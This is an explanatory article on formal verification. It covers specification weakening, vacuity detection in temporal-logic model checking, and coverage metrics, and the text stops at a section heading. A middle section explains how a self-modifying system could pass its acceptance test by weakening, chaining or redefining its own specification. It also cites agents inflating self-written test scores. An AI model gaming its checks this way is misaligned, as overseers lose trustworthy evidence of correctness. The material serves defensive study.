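# Specification weakening and vacuity detection in verified systems

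## What a proof of correctness establishes, and how a specification can be weakened

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, either a computer program or a circuit, meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do. Hardware designers use it on circuits, and researchers have applied it to an operating-system kernel, a C compiler, several distributed systems and a cryptographic library. The proof does not establish whether the specification captures what anybody wanted.

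Specification weakening means replacing a specification with a less demanding one. The original system can still be proved to meet the new specification, but a much worse system may meet it too. Vacuity detection is a family of methods for finding specifications that a system meets too easily. Both matter more now that language models write programs together with their specifications. They also bear on the older theoretical question of what happens when a system can rewrite both itself and the requirements a verifier checks it against.

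### Systems, specifications and proofs

A device receives requests on one wire and acknowledges them on another. At each clock tick, each wire is either on or off. The values of all the system's variables, such as these wires, at one tick make up a state, and an infinite sequence of states is a behaviour. For verification, the system is the set of behaviours it can produce. A specification defines the set of acceptable behaviours, and the system satisfies it if every behaviour the system can produce is in that set.

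Engineers often write specifications for such devices in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "always", X means "at the next step" and F means "eventually". A typical requirement looks like this:

G(request → X acknowledge)

It is easiest to read from the inside out. "X acknowledge" is true at a given step if the acknowledge wire is on one step later. The arrow is the "if … then" of logic, which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. G then requires the whole conditional to hold at every step. So the formula means: always, if there is a request now, there is an acknowledgement at the next step. Suppose requests arrive at steps 3 and 7. A device that acknowledges at steps 4 and 8 satisfies the formula, and one that acknowledges at steps 4 and 9 violates it at step 7. At a step with no request the conditional is true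 whatever the acknowledge wire does, so a behaviour with no requests at all satisfies the formula too. Putting F in place of X gives G(request → F acknowledge), which allows any finite delay. (Some tools use a branching-time logic, in which a state may have several possible futures. The operators there become AG, AX and AF, where A means "on every future".)

If the system has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can explore all its behaviours and decide automatically whether it meets its specification. Ordinary software usually needs a different method and a different kind of specification, a contract. The contract has a precondition P, which says which inputs are admissible, and a postcondition Q, which relates each input to its permitted outputs. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) define a program M as satisfying the contract (P, Q) when Q(x, M(x)) holds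 for every input x that meets P. Their work concerns Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets the contract. Harder theorems can be proved in proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, where a person or an AI system writes the proof and a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks each step.

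A machine-checked proof is very strong evidence for what it proves. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, have proved that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes "and nothing more". They report no functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. They still test verified code, partly to check whether the specification matches what they intended. As they put it, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

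### Weakening by implication

A replacement specification S′ is weaker than the original S if S implies S′ but S′ does not imply S. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, note that implication here amounts to set inclusion, so S′ allows every behaviour that S allows and, if it is strictly weaker, some others too. For example, G(request → F acknowledge), which requires every request to be acknowledged eventually, is weaker than G(request → X acknowledge), which requires acknowledgement at the next step. A device that always answers at the next step satisfies both, but a device that takes two steps satisfies only the version with F.

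Weakening a specification never breaks a proof. If a system satisfies S, and S implies S′, then the system also satisfies S′, so whoever makes the edit sees the same success message as before. But systems that violate S may now pass too.

The weakest possible specification is "true", which every system satisfies. In Dafny it is written `ensures true`. A program under that contract still has to terminate and avoid errors such as reading past the end of an array, but its output can be anything. Language models occasionally write this specification. *Re:Form* (2025), a project that trained models to write Dafny specifications, analysed 115 failures and found three literal cases of `ensures true`. Another 60 specifications were weaker than the reference version but not empty, which suggests that partial weakening is more common.

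Leaving out the postcondition has the same effect as writing `true`. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Python code through Dafny, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On 164 short programming tasks with ten attempts each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, and 94.7% of those accepted had no `ensures` clause. The model was not cheating, since it followed the example in the method's prompt, which had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the metric. For most of these programs, the 99.1% verification rate mainly reflected termination and well-formedness, although it sounds like a measure of correctness.

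Implication does not rank every pair of specifications. Cavezza and colleagues give the example of G(a ∧ b) and G(c), neither of which implies the other. Replacing the first with the second is not weakening in the strict sense, but it removes the requirement on a and b. Cavezza and colleagues propose a numerical measure based on how fast the number of permitted behaviours grows with their length. It ranks G(c) as more permissive, because G(c) allows four of the eight combinations of a, b and c at each step, while G(a ∧ b) allows two. The measure is useful for comparing how much freedom specifications leave, but it does not show which requirement mattered. A safer way to protect a specification is to check whether the new version implies the old one. If it does, everything the old version enforced is still enforced; otherwise something has been lost, even if new requirements were added.

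### Four routes to an easier proof

An edit can make a proof easier without looking like a deletion. The table applies four routes to the request formula.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting or loosening a requirement | Replace X by F, so that the acknowledgement may come after any delay |
| Adding an assumption that is rarely or never met | G((request ∧ test_mode) → X acknowledge), for a product that never enters test mode |
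| Redefining a word that the specification uses | Keep the text, but define "acknowledge" as "the acknowledge wire is on or off" |
| Changing the system so that the trigger never arises | Keep the text and the definitions, but build a device that never raises a request |

Loosening is the easiest to see because it changes the text of the requirement itself, but a loose requirement can still look reasonable. Silva and colleagues discuss a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`. They replaced the whole body of the program with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted that too. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

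Adding an assumption is a more confusing way to weaken a specification, because it makes the specification longer. Many specifications have the form "assumption → guarantee", where the assumption describes the environment and the guarantee describes the system. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out that this implication places no restriction on the system once the environment violates the assumption. Each added assumption therefore leaves the system unrestricted in more situations. In the extreme case, no input meets the precondition, so any program satisfies the contract. Silva and colleagues test for this by adding `assert false` at the end of a proof. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other. The solver is incomplete, so the test can miss a contradiction. It also doesn't detect an assumption that is rarely true, such as one that holds only in a test mode engineers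 use twice a year.

A specification can also be weakened by changing the definition of a term it uses, which a reader who looks only at the requirement will miss. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition uses a predicate named `MaxCorrect`. The definition of `MaxCorrect`, elsewhere in the code, accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. The Lean developers treat this as a realistic form of attack. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator, which checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, exactly match a trusted original. Someone must still check that the trusted original expresses what its writer intended.

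The last route leaves the specification unchanged, so strictly speaking nothing has been weakened. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. A system that never generates requests satisfies it, because the condition never applies. This is antecedent failure, the simplest form of vacuous satisfaction. A specification is satisfied vacuously when some part of it plays no role in the result. Detecting this requires examining the system and the specification together, since comparing specifications cannot reveal it.

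### Self-modifiers and their acceptance tests

In ordinary projects, the program being verified is separate from the person who edits the specification. A self-modifier is a system that can replace its own program and possibly also the specification it is verified against. The best-known theoretical design is the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts that because such proofs are unavailable, the self-modifying systems people have built mostly run the new code and measure the result. The modifications can be small. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes an airline booking agent whose records show it cancelling bookings without asking. An automated loop adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the agent's instructions, a language model approves the edit, and the edit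 goes live without a human having written it.

Any self-modifying system needs an acceptance test, a rule that decides whether to adopt a proposed modification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no test that always halts with a verdict can both reject every non-improvement and catch every available improvement. A test based on proof gives up the second aim, rejecting some good modifications in exchange for certainty about the ones it accepts. The value of that certainty depends on the specification used in the proof.

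Write P and S for the current program and specification, and P′ and S′ for the proposed ones. There are two obvious tests:

- The new-specification test accepts if P′ satisfies S′.
- The old-specification test accepts if P′ satisfies S.

A self-modifier can pass the new-specification test just by weakening the specification, though the test may look natural because S′ is the specification in force after the change. If S′ is "true", any program P′ satisfies it, however bad, and the proof is immediate. A less conspicuous method is to let S′ be "S or D", where D is a formula that describes what P′ actually does. Since S implies "S or D", this is a weakening (or no change, if D adds nothing), and P′ satisfies S′ because it satisfies D. Such an S′ exists as long as the specification language can describe P′, and finding it doesn't require improving the program. In practice the edit could be quite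 small. If P′ drops requests whenever its buffer is full, the specification G(request → (X acknowledge ∨ buffer_full)) looks like sensible engineering but permits the fault.

Weakenings also accumulate. A specification might first require an acknowledgement at the next step, then within two steps, then within ten, then after any finite delay, and finally not at all. Each version implies the one after it. A self-modifying system could adopt these five specifications in order, with a valid proof at every change, and end with no obligation to acknowledge anything.

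A similar problem already occurs when tests are used instead of proofs. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that maintain their own tests while they revise their own behaviour. These agents can raise their test scores without improving the behaviour they deploy. Ordinary tests are a looser standard than a formal specification, but here, as in the new-specification test, the system being checked also writes the checks.

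The old-specification test removes the immediate incentive to weaken the specification, because the new specification S′ does not appear in it, but it leaves a gap in the next round. A self-modifier can keep its program correct, pass the test against S, and install "true" as its new specification. In the next round "true" is the old specification, so every program passes. To close the gap, the test must either use the original S in every round or require a second proof that S′ implies S. Both versions must also keep the definitions behind S fixed, or a self-modifier can get around the test by changing them. Neither version prevents a modification that stops the triggering condition from arising, since the resulting program does satisfy S.

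### Honest mistakes and legitimate changes

A weak specification does not prove bad intent, and experts who wrote the following systems with care still left gaps in their specifications. Silva and colleagues recount how an earlier team found that IronFleet, a verified distributed system, was not required by its specification to execute each request exactly once. The implementation did so anyway, but when the team disabled that feature with a small patch, the system still passed verification. Another project found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

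Models make comparable errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a set of exercises in turning informal problems into specifications, one task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. gpt5.3-codex wrote a check that they were not both even, which admits 3 and 6. Such errors are easy to miss because the intended program also satisfies the faulty specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) states that a specification that verifies its own reference program "has established almost nothing". The project therefore has an AI agent attack each specification with wrong programs. In one case, two wrong programs had verified against an earlier draft.

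Labels of specification strength are not much help either. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every admissible input. They checked the single-program files that the benchmark VeriEquivBench had labelled strong, and showed that 70.2% of the specifications were weak by that definition. The definition is precise and checkable, but it measures only how tightly a specification constrains the output. A contract requiring the ladder program always to return 0 would count as strong, while one that allows any of several equally good answers would count as weak, even though it might be exactly right.

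Some weakenings are deliberate and sensible. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden et al., 2023) considers a drone that carries an organ for transplant. The drone must land when its battery falls below 10%, but it must also arrive in time, and turbulence can put these requirements in conflict. The software can then weaken the safety requirement in flight, for example by lowering the landing threshold to 5%, so that the drone can complete the delivery. It looks for the smallest sufficient change, within limits for each requirement that the operator sets in advance and the software cannot alter.

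A proof of correctness cannot show whether a specification was weakened for a legitimate reason, by mistake, or to make verification succeed, because it covers only the program and the current specification, not the previous specification or the reason for the change.

Comparing the old and new versions of a specification helps, but it can't always show which change is right. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication bus between two devices. Its specification assumes that nobody ever locks the bus, and it has four guarantees, one of which forbids granting access while the bus is locked. When somebody does lock the bus, the assumption has to change. An earlier automated repair method replaced both the assumption and that guarantee with "true", which leaves the circuit free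 to grant access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues show that one can keep all four guarantees by assuming instead that the bus always eventually becomes unlocked again. Either repair yields a circuit with a valid proof, and each new specification implies the original. Because the original assumed that no lock ever occurs, its guarantee about locked buses had never constrained anything, and deleting it removed nothing that the specification had enforced. Choosing the right repair requires knowing why an engineer wrote that guarantee.

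## Vacuity checking in IBM's hardware verification

Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant coined the term antecedent failure in 1994 for requirements that hold only because their triggering condition never occurs. Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, the group found that these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, its specification, or the environment, the part of the model that supplies the circuit's inputs.

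A model checker's ordinary output gives no hint of such problems. When a formula fails, the tool produces a counterexample, a behaviour that violates the formula, which the engineer can study. When a formula passes, most tools provide nothing further, as Ben-David and Kupferman point out in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. An engineer who forgets to connect the request wire in the environment therefore sees only a success message. The IBM group wanted the tool to warn about vacuous passes and to show an example behaviour for the other passes. Studying these examples exposed a problem in about 10% of the formulas that had passed non-vacuously. Both percentages are rough because they summarise one laboratory's experience, but they suggest that a first success message was poor evidence of a correct design.

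### When a part of a formula matters

A subformula is any part of a formula that is itself a formula. In G(request → X acknowledge), the subformulas include request, acknowledge, X acknowledge and the whole conditional. Write φ[ψ ← θ] for the formula φ with θ put in place of its part ψ. Beer and colleagues' two definitions are then:

- ψ affects φ in a system M if, for at least one formula θ, M satisfies one of φ and φ[ψ ← θ] but not the other.
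- M satisfies φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and some subformula of φ does not affect φ in M.

The first definition is impossible to apply directly because there are infinitely many formulas θ to try. The solution depends on polarity. A subformula has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations and negative polarity if it is under an odd number. Since "A → B" means "not A, or B", request is negative and acknowledge is positive in the request formula.

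Polarity matters because "and", "or", G, X and F are all monotonic, meaning that making an input true at more steps never makes the result true at fewer. Negation reverses this effect, and a second negation restores it. Making a subformula true at more steps therefore makes the whole formula easier to satisfy if the subformula is positive, and harder if it is negative.

Now suppose ψ occurs once in φ, with positive polarity. Any θ is true at least as often as the constant "false", which is never true, and at most as often as the constant "true". So for every θ:

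φ[ψ ← false] ⟹ φ[ψ ← θ] ⟹ φ[ψ ← true]

If M satisfies φ[ψ ← false], it also satisfies φ[ψ ← θ] for every θ, including the original ψ, so ψ does not affect φ. If M satisfies φ but violates φ[ψ ← false], then "false" is a θ that changes the result, so ψ does affect φ. One extra model-checking run is therefore enough to determine whether ψ affects φ. For a subformula with negative polarity, the implications are reversed, and the extra run uses "true".

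This replacement theorem reduces an infinite search to one run for each occurrence of a subformula, and it is enough to test only the occurrences of individual variables. If M satisfies the formula after the worst possible replacement of a larger part, it also satisfies the formula after any milder change inside that part, such as replacing one of its variables. So if M fails the formula after each single-variable replacement, it will also fail after the replacement of any larger part. A formula with n occurrences of variables therefore needs at most n extra runs.

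### The request formula, worked through

G(request → X acknowledge) contains two variables, so a full check takes two extra runs.

Replacing acknowledge with "false" gives G(request → X false). Since "false" never holds at the next step, the conditional is true only at steps without a request, so the formula reduces to G(¬request), "there is never a request". Replacing request with "true" gives G(true → X acknowledge), which reduces to G X acknowledge, "the acknowledge wire is on at every step after the first". All three devices below satisfy the original formula.

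| Device | G(¬request) | G X acknowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never receives a request; acknowledge wire always off | holds | fails | vacuous: acknowledge plays no role |
| Receives occasional requests and acknowledges each at the next step, but never otherwise | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| Receives occasional requests; acknowledge wire stuck on | fails | holds | vacuous: request plays no role |

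The first device shows antecedent failure. The variable acknowledge is irrelevant because request never occurs. The variable request still affects whether the formula holds, because the device would fail the formula if request were replaced with "true".

The stuck wire is a different fault. Checking the original formula can never detect it, because a device that acknowledges constantly also acknowledges every request. A check only for missing requests won't detect it either.

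For the second device, the failure of G(¬request) is useful in itself. The model checker has to produce a counterexample to "there is never a request", so the counterexample must contain a request. Because the device satisfies the original formula, an acknowledgement must follow. For instance, the request might arrive at step 3 and the acknowledgement at step 4. Beer and colleagues called such a trace an interesting witness, meaning a behaviour that satisfies the formula for a non-trivial reason. Producing it takes almost no extra computation, because it comes from the same run that ruled out vacuity, and an engineer can compare it with the intended design. The trace might show, for example, that the only request the model ever generates arrives while the circuit is still resetting. No vacuity check would flag that, but a person who knows the circuit might notice it at once.

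### How many replacements are worth trying

The IBM method covered a restricted class of formulas, in which each two-sided operator has at most one side that counts as interesting. It replaced only the smallest interesting subformula instead of trying every variable. In the request formula, that subformula is acknowledge, so the method detects the missing requests but not the stuck wire. These limits mean it needs only one extra run per formula, usually on something very simple.

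Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi removed the restriction in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). They extended the theory to CTL\*, a much richer branching-time logic, and treated every subformula as a candidate. Their method is more thorough, but the work can grow with the square of the formula's length if an engineer checks each replacement separately. They left open whether the additional checks would find anything useful.

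Purandare and Somenzi tested IBM's method in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002). One test case was a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers in three clock cycles. Many of its requirements have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q), which means that whenever p holds, q holds three steps later. IBM's method replaces q with "false", which reduces the formula to AG(¬p). This fails immediately because p holds in the first cycle of some computation, so the method reports no problem.

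Replacing every variable gave very different results. One formula required the output to be valid whenever an operation started with valid inputs, where "valid" excludes certain very small numbers that the circuit does not support. Of its 24 replacements, 20 passed. Purandare and Somenzi investigated these passes and found that the environment never assigned a value to the circuit's start input, and that an overflow could corrupt the highest bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid for any inputs, so they could strengthen the formula by removing its unnecessary "if" part.

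They then checked 588 formulas on 88 models, and 470 passed. The tool tried 2,880 replacements in the passing formulas and found 547 vacuous passes (19%), spread over 100 formulas in 35 models. The IBM method applied to 411 of the 588 formulas and found vacuity in 34 of them, in 8 models. The thorough check flagged about three times as many formulas, partly because it could examine more of them.

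About a fifth of the passing formulas were vacuous. This happens to match the IBM figure, but the two are not directly comparable. IBM's figure comes from first runs on new designs with one replacement per formula, while this one comes from a mixed collection of models and a much finer check. Five of the 88 models account for 310 of the 547 vacuous passes. Purandare and Somenzi judged that most vacuous passes led to better verification, but they support this with case studies and do not count how many of the 547 came from real faults.

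The algorithm checks the original formula and all its replacements in a single pass, from the variables up. At each stage, it computes the set of states where each version holds. By monotonicity, the set for a strengthened version lies inside the set for the original, or contains it if the polarity is negative, so the tool can use one set to start computing the other. The worst-case running time still grows with the square of the formula's length, but in most of the experiments the whole check took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally less.

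### What happens when a variable appears twice

The replacement theorem assumes that ψ occurs once, or at least that all its occurrences have the same polarity. Gurfinkel and Chechik illustrate the problem with mixed polarity using the branching-time formula (AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p), which is true when p holds in every possible next state or in none. Replacing p with "true" satisfies the left half and replacing it with "false" satisfies the right half, so the formula holds in any system with either constant. Yet p may still matter. If the system has two possible next states, and some other variable is on in one and off in the other, replacing p with that variable makes the formula fail, so the constants no longer represent the worst case.

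Roy Armoni and colleagues raised this objection in 2003. They also objected that, under the original definition, a change to the model unrelated to the formula could alter the verdict. For example, G(p → X p) means "once p is on, it stays on". If a model's only variable is p, and p is always on, then any formula θ built from p alone has the same truth value at every step. Replacing p with θ gives G(θ → X θ), which always holds, so p does not affect the formula. If the model gains an unrelated wire q that switches on and off, replacing p with q gives G(q → X q), which fails, so p now affects the formula even though its behavior has not changed.

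Armoni and colleagues solved both problems for linear-time logic by replacing ψ with a new variable x that may take any value at any step. In effect, the engineer adds a wire that nothing controls and checks whether the formula still holds whatever values the wire takes. This requires only ordinary model checking, and the result no longer depends on which other wires the model includes.

Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that the repair fails in branching-time logic because it can give different verdicts for two models that no formula of the logic can distinguish. Their definition, bisimulation vacuity, requires the same verdict for all such models. Checking it can take exponential time for CTL, a widely used branching-time logic. But for formulas that refer only to what happens on every possible future, checking whether a pass is vacuous reduces to ordinary model checking. When a subformula occurs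 only once, the new definition agrees with the original one, so the results for G(request → X acknowledge) are unaffected.

A further objection, from Petric Maretic, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2015), is that all of these definitions depend on how a formula is written, so two formulas with the same meaning can get different verdicts. For example, G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant) requires a grant to come eventually, whether or not the device is busy. This is equivalent to G F grant, "there is always another grant to come". Every system that satisfies the long version satisfies it vacuously, because busy makes no difference. No system satisfies the short version vacuously, because its only variable is grant, and G F false is impossible. Petric Maretic and colleagues propose a definition under which equivalent formulas always get the same verdict. Without such a definition, an editor can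 remove a vacuity warning by rewording a specification without making it any stronger.

### False alarms

Some vacuous passes are harmless. Purandare and Somenzi give an example from the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which several processes share resources. A formula forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick. The check reports parts of the formula as unnecessary, but only because the model stores each philosopher's state in two variables that allow a shorter formula for the same rule. Purandare and Somenzi regard such reports as noise, which they accept because of the faults the check finds.

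Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a more awkward case, a traffic light with the requirement G(car → F green), which means that every car that arrives eventually gets a green light. Many traffic lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting. Such a light satisfies G F green, so the variable car doesn't affect the result and the pass is vacuous. The requirement is arguably too weak for that light, but engineers often apply one generic set of formulas to many systems, and this formula makes sense for lights that respond to cars.

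According to Ben-David and Kupferman, alarms like this often lead designers to dismiss vacuity results, and some tools report only particular kinds of vacuity so that users don't lose patience. They propose ranking the results. For each strengthened formula that the system satisfies, they calculate the probability that a random behaviour satisfies it, with every variable on or off with probability ½ at each step. The lower the probability, the more suspicious the result. For the requirement G(request → F acknowledge), the strengthened formula G(¬request) has probability 0, because a random behaviour will almost certainly contain a request at some point, while G F acknowledge has probability 1. A system without requests therefore ranks as more suspicious than one that simply keeps acknowledging.

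The ranking is less helpful for the version with X, because both G(¬request) and G X acknowledge have probability 0. Ben-David and Kupferman suggest dropping the outer G in such cases and measuring how much each replacement lowers the probability of what remains. The conditional request → X acknowledge has probability ¾, and each replacement lowers it to ½, so the missing request and the stuck wire still tie. That seems reasonable, since both are serious. Ben-David and Kupferman justify the ranking with worked examples like these and an appeal to experience, not with a study of whether designers who used it found more faults.

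### Checking a specification without a system

Everything so far requires a finished model to check. In some projects the specification comes first, and in synthesis a program generates the system from it automatically. In 2008, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, asked what vacuity could mean when there is no system yet. They considered two definitions:

- A formula is inherently vacuous by mutation if it has a subformula that one can replace with a freely varying x without changing the formula's meaning.
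- A formula is inherently vacuous by model if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously.

Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions coincide, although the definition by model looks broader because a different subformula might be irrelevant in each system. Suppose no subformula is irrelevant in every system. Then each subformula matters in some system that satisfies the formula. These systems can be combined into one that can start as any of them. The combined system also satisfies the formula, and every subformula matters in at least one of its components, so it satisfies the formula non-vacuously. Hence, if every system that satisfies a formula does so vacuously, a single subformula must be irrelevant in all of them.

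The test checks whether any behaviour satisfies φ but violates φ with x in place of ψ. If none does, ψ is irrelevant. This is about as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, a standard check on specifications. The test is much harder if the specification distinguishes inputs from outputs and the system has to handle every possible input, but its difficulty is still comparable to that of deciding whether any system could meet the specification.

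Fisman and colleagues argue that inherent vacuity is common in practice. An earlier experiment on a real hardware block found that 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. This can happen when different people write different parts of a specification. One might write G(busy → F grant) and another G(¬busy → F grant), without either noticing that the two formulas together make busy irrelevant. A simple mistake can also cause it. Someone who means "if the error signal is on, it stays on forever" might write G(error → (error U error)), where U means "until". But "error until error" is true at any step where error is on, so the formula is a tautology.

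A warning does not always mean that the formula should change. Engineers may want to keep the two grant requirements separate because they plan to give each a different deadline later. They still benefit from knowing that, for now, they have required endless grants in every mode.

Fisman and colleagues also describe a variant that reports a formula if some replacement makes it strictly stronger but still possible to implement. For G(request → F(grant₁ ∨ grant₂)), it reports that the specification could always require grant₁, or always require grant₂. A designer might then realise that the device should eventually give both grants after each request. This variant comes closer to detecting weakness than the other versions, but specifications often leave such choices open on purpose, so the designer still has to check whether this one was intended.

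### Weak specifications that pass

A vacuity verdict applies only to the system checked. The earlier formula G((request ∧ test_mode) → X acknowledge) passes vacuously in a product that never enters test mode, but not necessarily in a laboratory unit that sometimes does. So the engineer has to repeat the check whenever the system or its environment changes. Checking the formula for inherent vacuity cannot replace these repeated checks, because the formula is meaningful for some systems.

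A single request in any possible behaviour is also enough to prevent the warning, because G(¬request) then fails. A device that accepts one request at start-up, acknowledges it correctly and ignores the request line from then on therefore passes the check for antecedent failure. The interesting witness would show a normal request and acknowledgement, and the verdict would not show that the requirement applies only once in the device's lifetime.

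The constant "true" escapes for a different reason. Its only subformula is itself, and replacing it with "false" gives a formula that no system satisfies. By definition, then, the subformula affects the result, and the check reports no vacuity. Armoni and colleagues' version of the check does catch tautologies that contain a variable, because replacing every occurrence of the variable with a free x leaves another tautology, which shows that the variable is irrelevant. A separate tautology check catches "true" by testing whether any behaviour would violate the specification.

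Current tools treat the two checks separately. *Checking Specifications*, the documentation for Certora's commercial verification tool, describes a vacuity check that appends `assert false` to each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches its end. This is a form of the IBM replacement, with `false` in place of the conclusion, and the Dafny test for contradictory assumptions works the same way. The documentation covers assertions that are always true under a different heading and warns that a vacuity check is a poor measure of coverage.

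Weak formulas can pass both checks. Suppose an editor loosens the request formula by replacing X with F, while the device still acknowledges each request at the next step. If requests can stop coming, both replacement formulas fail: G(¬request) because some requests occur, and G F acknowledge because acknowledgements stop when requests do. Every part of the new formula matters, so the check reports nothing. Samer and Veith (2004) make a related criticism in *Parameterized Vacuity*, arguing that the common definition of vacuity describes only extreme cases.

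Purandare and Somenzi suggest extending the check to also try stronger temporal operators. For the loosened formula, such a tool could change F back to X and find that the device still meets the stricter version. That would alert the editor that the specification requires less than the system delivers. But the warning would disappear once somebody replaced the device with a slower one, because the stricter version would then fail.

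The same is true of vacuity detection generally, because it looks for slack between what a specification requires and what the system does. A specification weakened just far enough to admit a faulty system may have no slack. An example is the earlier formula G(request → (X acknowledge ∨ buffer_full)), checked on a device that drops requests when its buffer is full and acknowledges all others at the next step. Replacing request with "true" makes the formula fail at idle steps, and replacing acknowledge with "false" makes it fail whenever a request arrives and there is room in the buffer. Replacing buffer_full with "false" restores the original requirement, which the device violates. All three replacements fail, so the tool reports that every part of the specification matters, including the part that permits the fault. *Vacuity in testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) contrasts this kind of check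 with one that alters the system instead of the formula.

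## Coverage and mutation testing: does the proof notice a change?

Vacuity checking does not show how much of the system the specification constrains. Every part of G(request → X acknowledge) may affect the result while the formula leaves most of the device's behavior unconstrained. To find out how much is constrained, an engineer makes one small change to a copy of the system, called a mutant, and repeats the verification against the same specification. If the check fails, the mutant is killed, and if it passes, the mutant survives. Each survivor is a different system that the specification also accepts.

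Coverage is an idea from testing, where it usually means the share of a design that the tests exercise. A model checker visits every reachable state, so that measure would always be 100%. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi instead count a part of the design as covered if the proof's success depends on it.

### Comparing a system with everything its specification allows

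One small device is enough to compare the methods. It turns its acknowledge wire on at exactly the steps right after a request. The request wire is an input and can change freely, so the device has four states, one for each combination of on and off for the two wires.

In 1999 Sagi Katz, Orna Grumberg and Danny Geist proposed comparing a system with a tableau of its specification, which is roughly the most permissive system that satisfies the specification. The comparison reports a mismatch if the tableau contains a behaviour that the system never produces. It also reports different parts of the system that the specification does not distinguish.

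The device fails this comparison when the request formula is its only specification. The formula allows an acknowledgement at step 4 with no request at step 3, which the device never produces. The engineer then has to decide whether the specification is too loose or the device lacks something. Adding G(¬request → X ¬acknowledge) forbids any acknowledgement without a request one step earlier. One mismatch remains, because neither formula restricts the acknowledge wire at the first step. If the engineer also requires the wire to be off at that step, the comparison passes, and the specification determines the wire's value at every step.

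In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi found this approach too strict. A system passes only if it matches the tableau step for step, and they want specifications to be much more abstract. For example, a requirement to answer within ten steps would produce mismatches unless the device sometimes used every permitted delay. They also object that the computation grows exponentially with the length of the specification, and that the method cannot handle requirements such as "eventually acknowledge". The comparison would immediately flag a specification of "true", but it would also flag most useful specifications.

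### Flipping one signal in one state

Hoskote, Kam and colleagues (1999), in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking*, developed a more forgiving measure at Intel. The engineer first verifies the system and chooses an output signal to observe, such as acknowledge. The rest is a loop:

1. Pick a state and flip the signal's value there, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. Check the same specification on this mutant.
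3. If the check fails, mark the state as covered.
4. Undo the flip and go on to the next state.

With several observed signals, a state counts as covered if flipping at least one of them makes the check fail. Coverage is the share of states that are covered. For the example device, the results are:

| State | Effect of flipping acknowledge | Request formula alone | With G(¬request → X ¬acknowledge) added |
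|---|---|---|---|
| request off, acknowledge off | an unrequested acknowledgement | survives | killed |
| request on, acknowledge off | an unrequested acknowledgement | survives | killed |
| request off, acknowledge on | a missing acknowledgement | killed | killed |
| request on, acknowledge on | a missing acknowledgement | killed | killed |

The request formula alone covers 50% of the states, and the two formulas together cover 100%. If an editor deletes the second formula, the proof still succeeds, but coverage falls to 50%.

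For a fixed system, weakening the specification can never raise coverage, because every mutant that survived the old specification also survives the new one. The weakest specification, "true", kills no mutants and scores 0%, although the standard vacuity check does not flag it. The formula G((request ∧ test_mode) → X acknowledge) also scores 0% on a product that never enters test mode.

Coverage can also stay the same when a specification is weakened. Suppose the editor keeps both formulas but loosens the first to G(request → F acknowledge). The flips in the last two rows still break the proof, because a single request followed by silence (third row) and a request wire that stays on forever (fourth row) never get an acknowledgement. The score is therefore 100% before and after the edit. A mutant that ignored only the first of several requests in a row would have shown the difference, because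 the original pair of formulas rejects it and the loosened pair accepts it. The method never produces that mutant, since it flips a state on every visit.

A score of 100% doesn't mean that the specification is complete, either. A device that turns its acknowledge wire on at the first step, for no reason, satisfies both formulas. The tableau comparison revealed this gap. The flipping method misses it because it flips a state on every visit, and the flips on later visits make the proof fail.

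The coverage score also depends on the choice of observed signals. In *Property coverage in formal verification* (2002), a patent on this metric, each property has its own observed signal.

### One model-checking run per state

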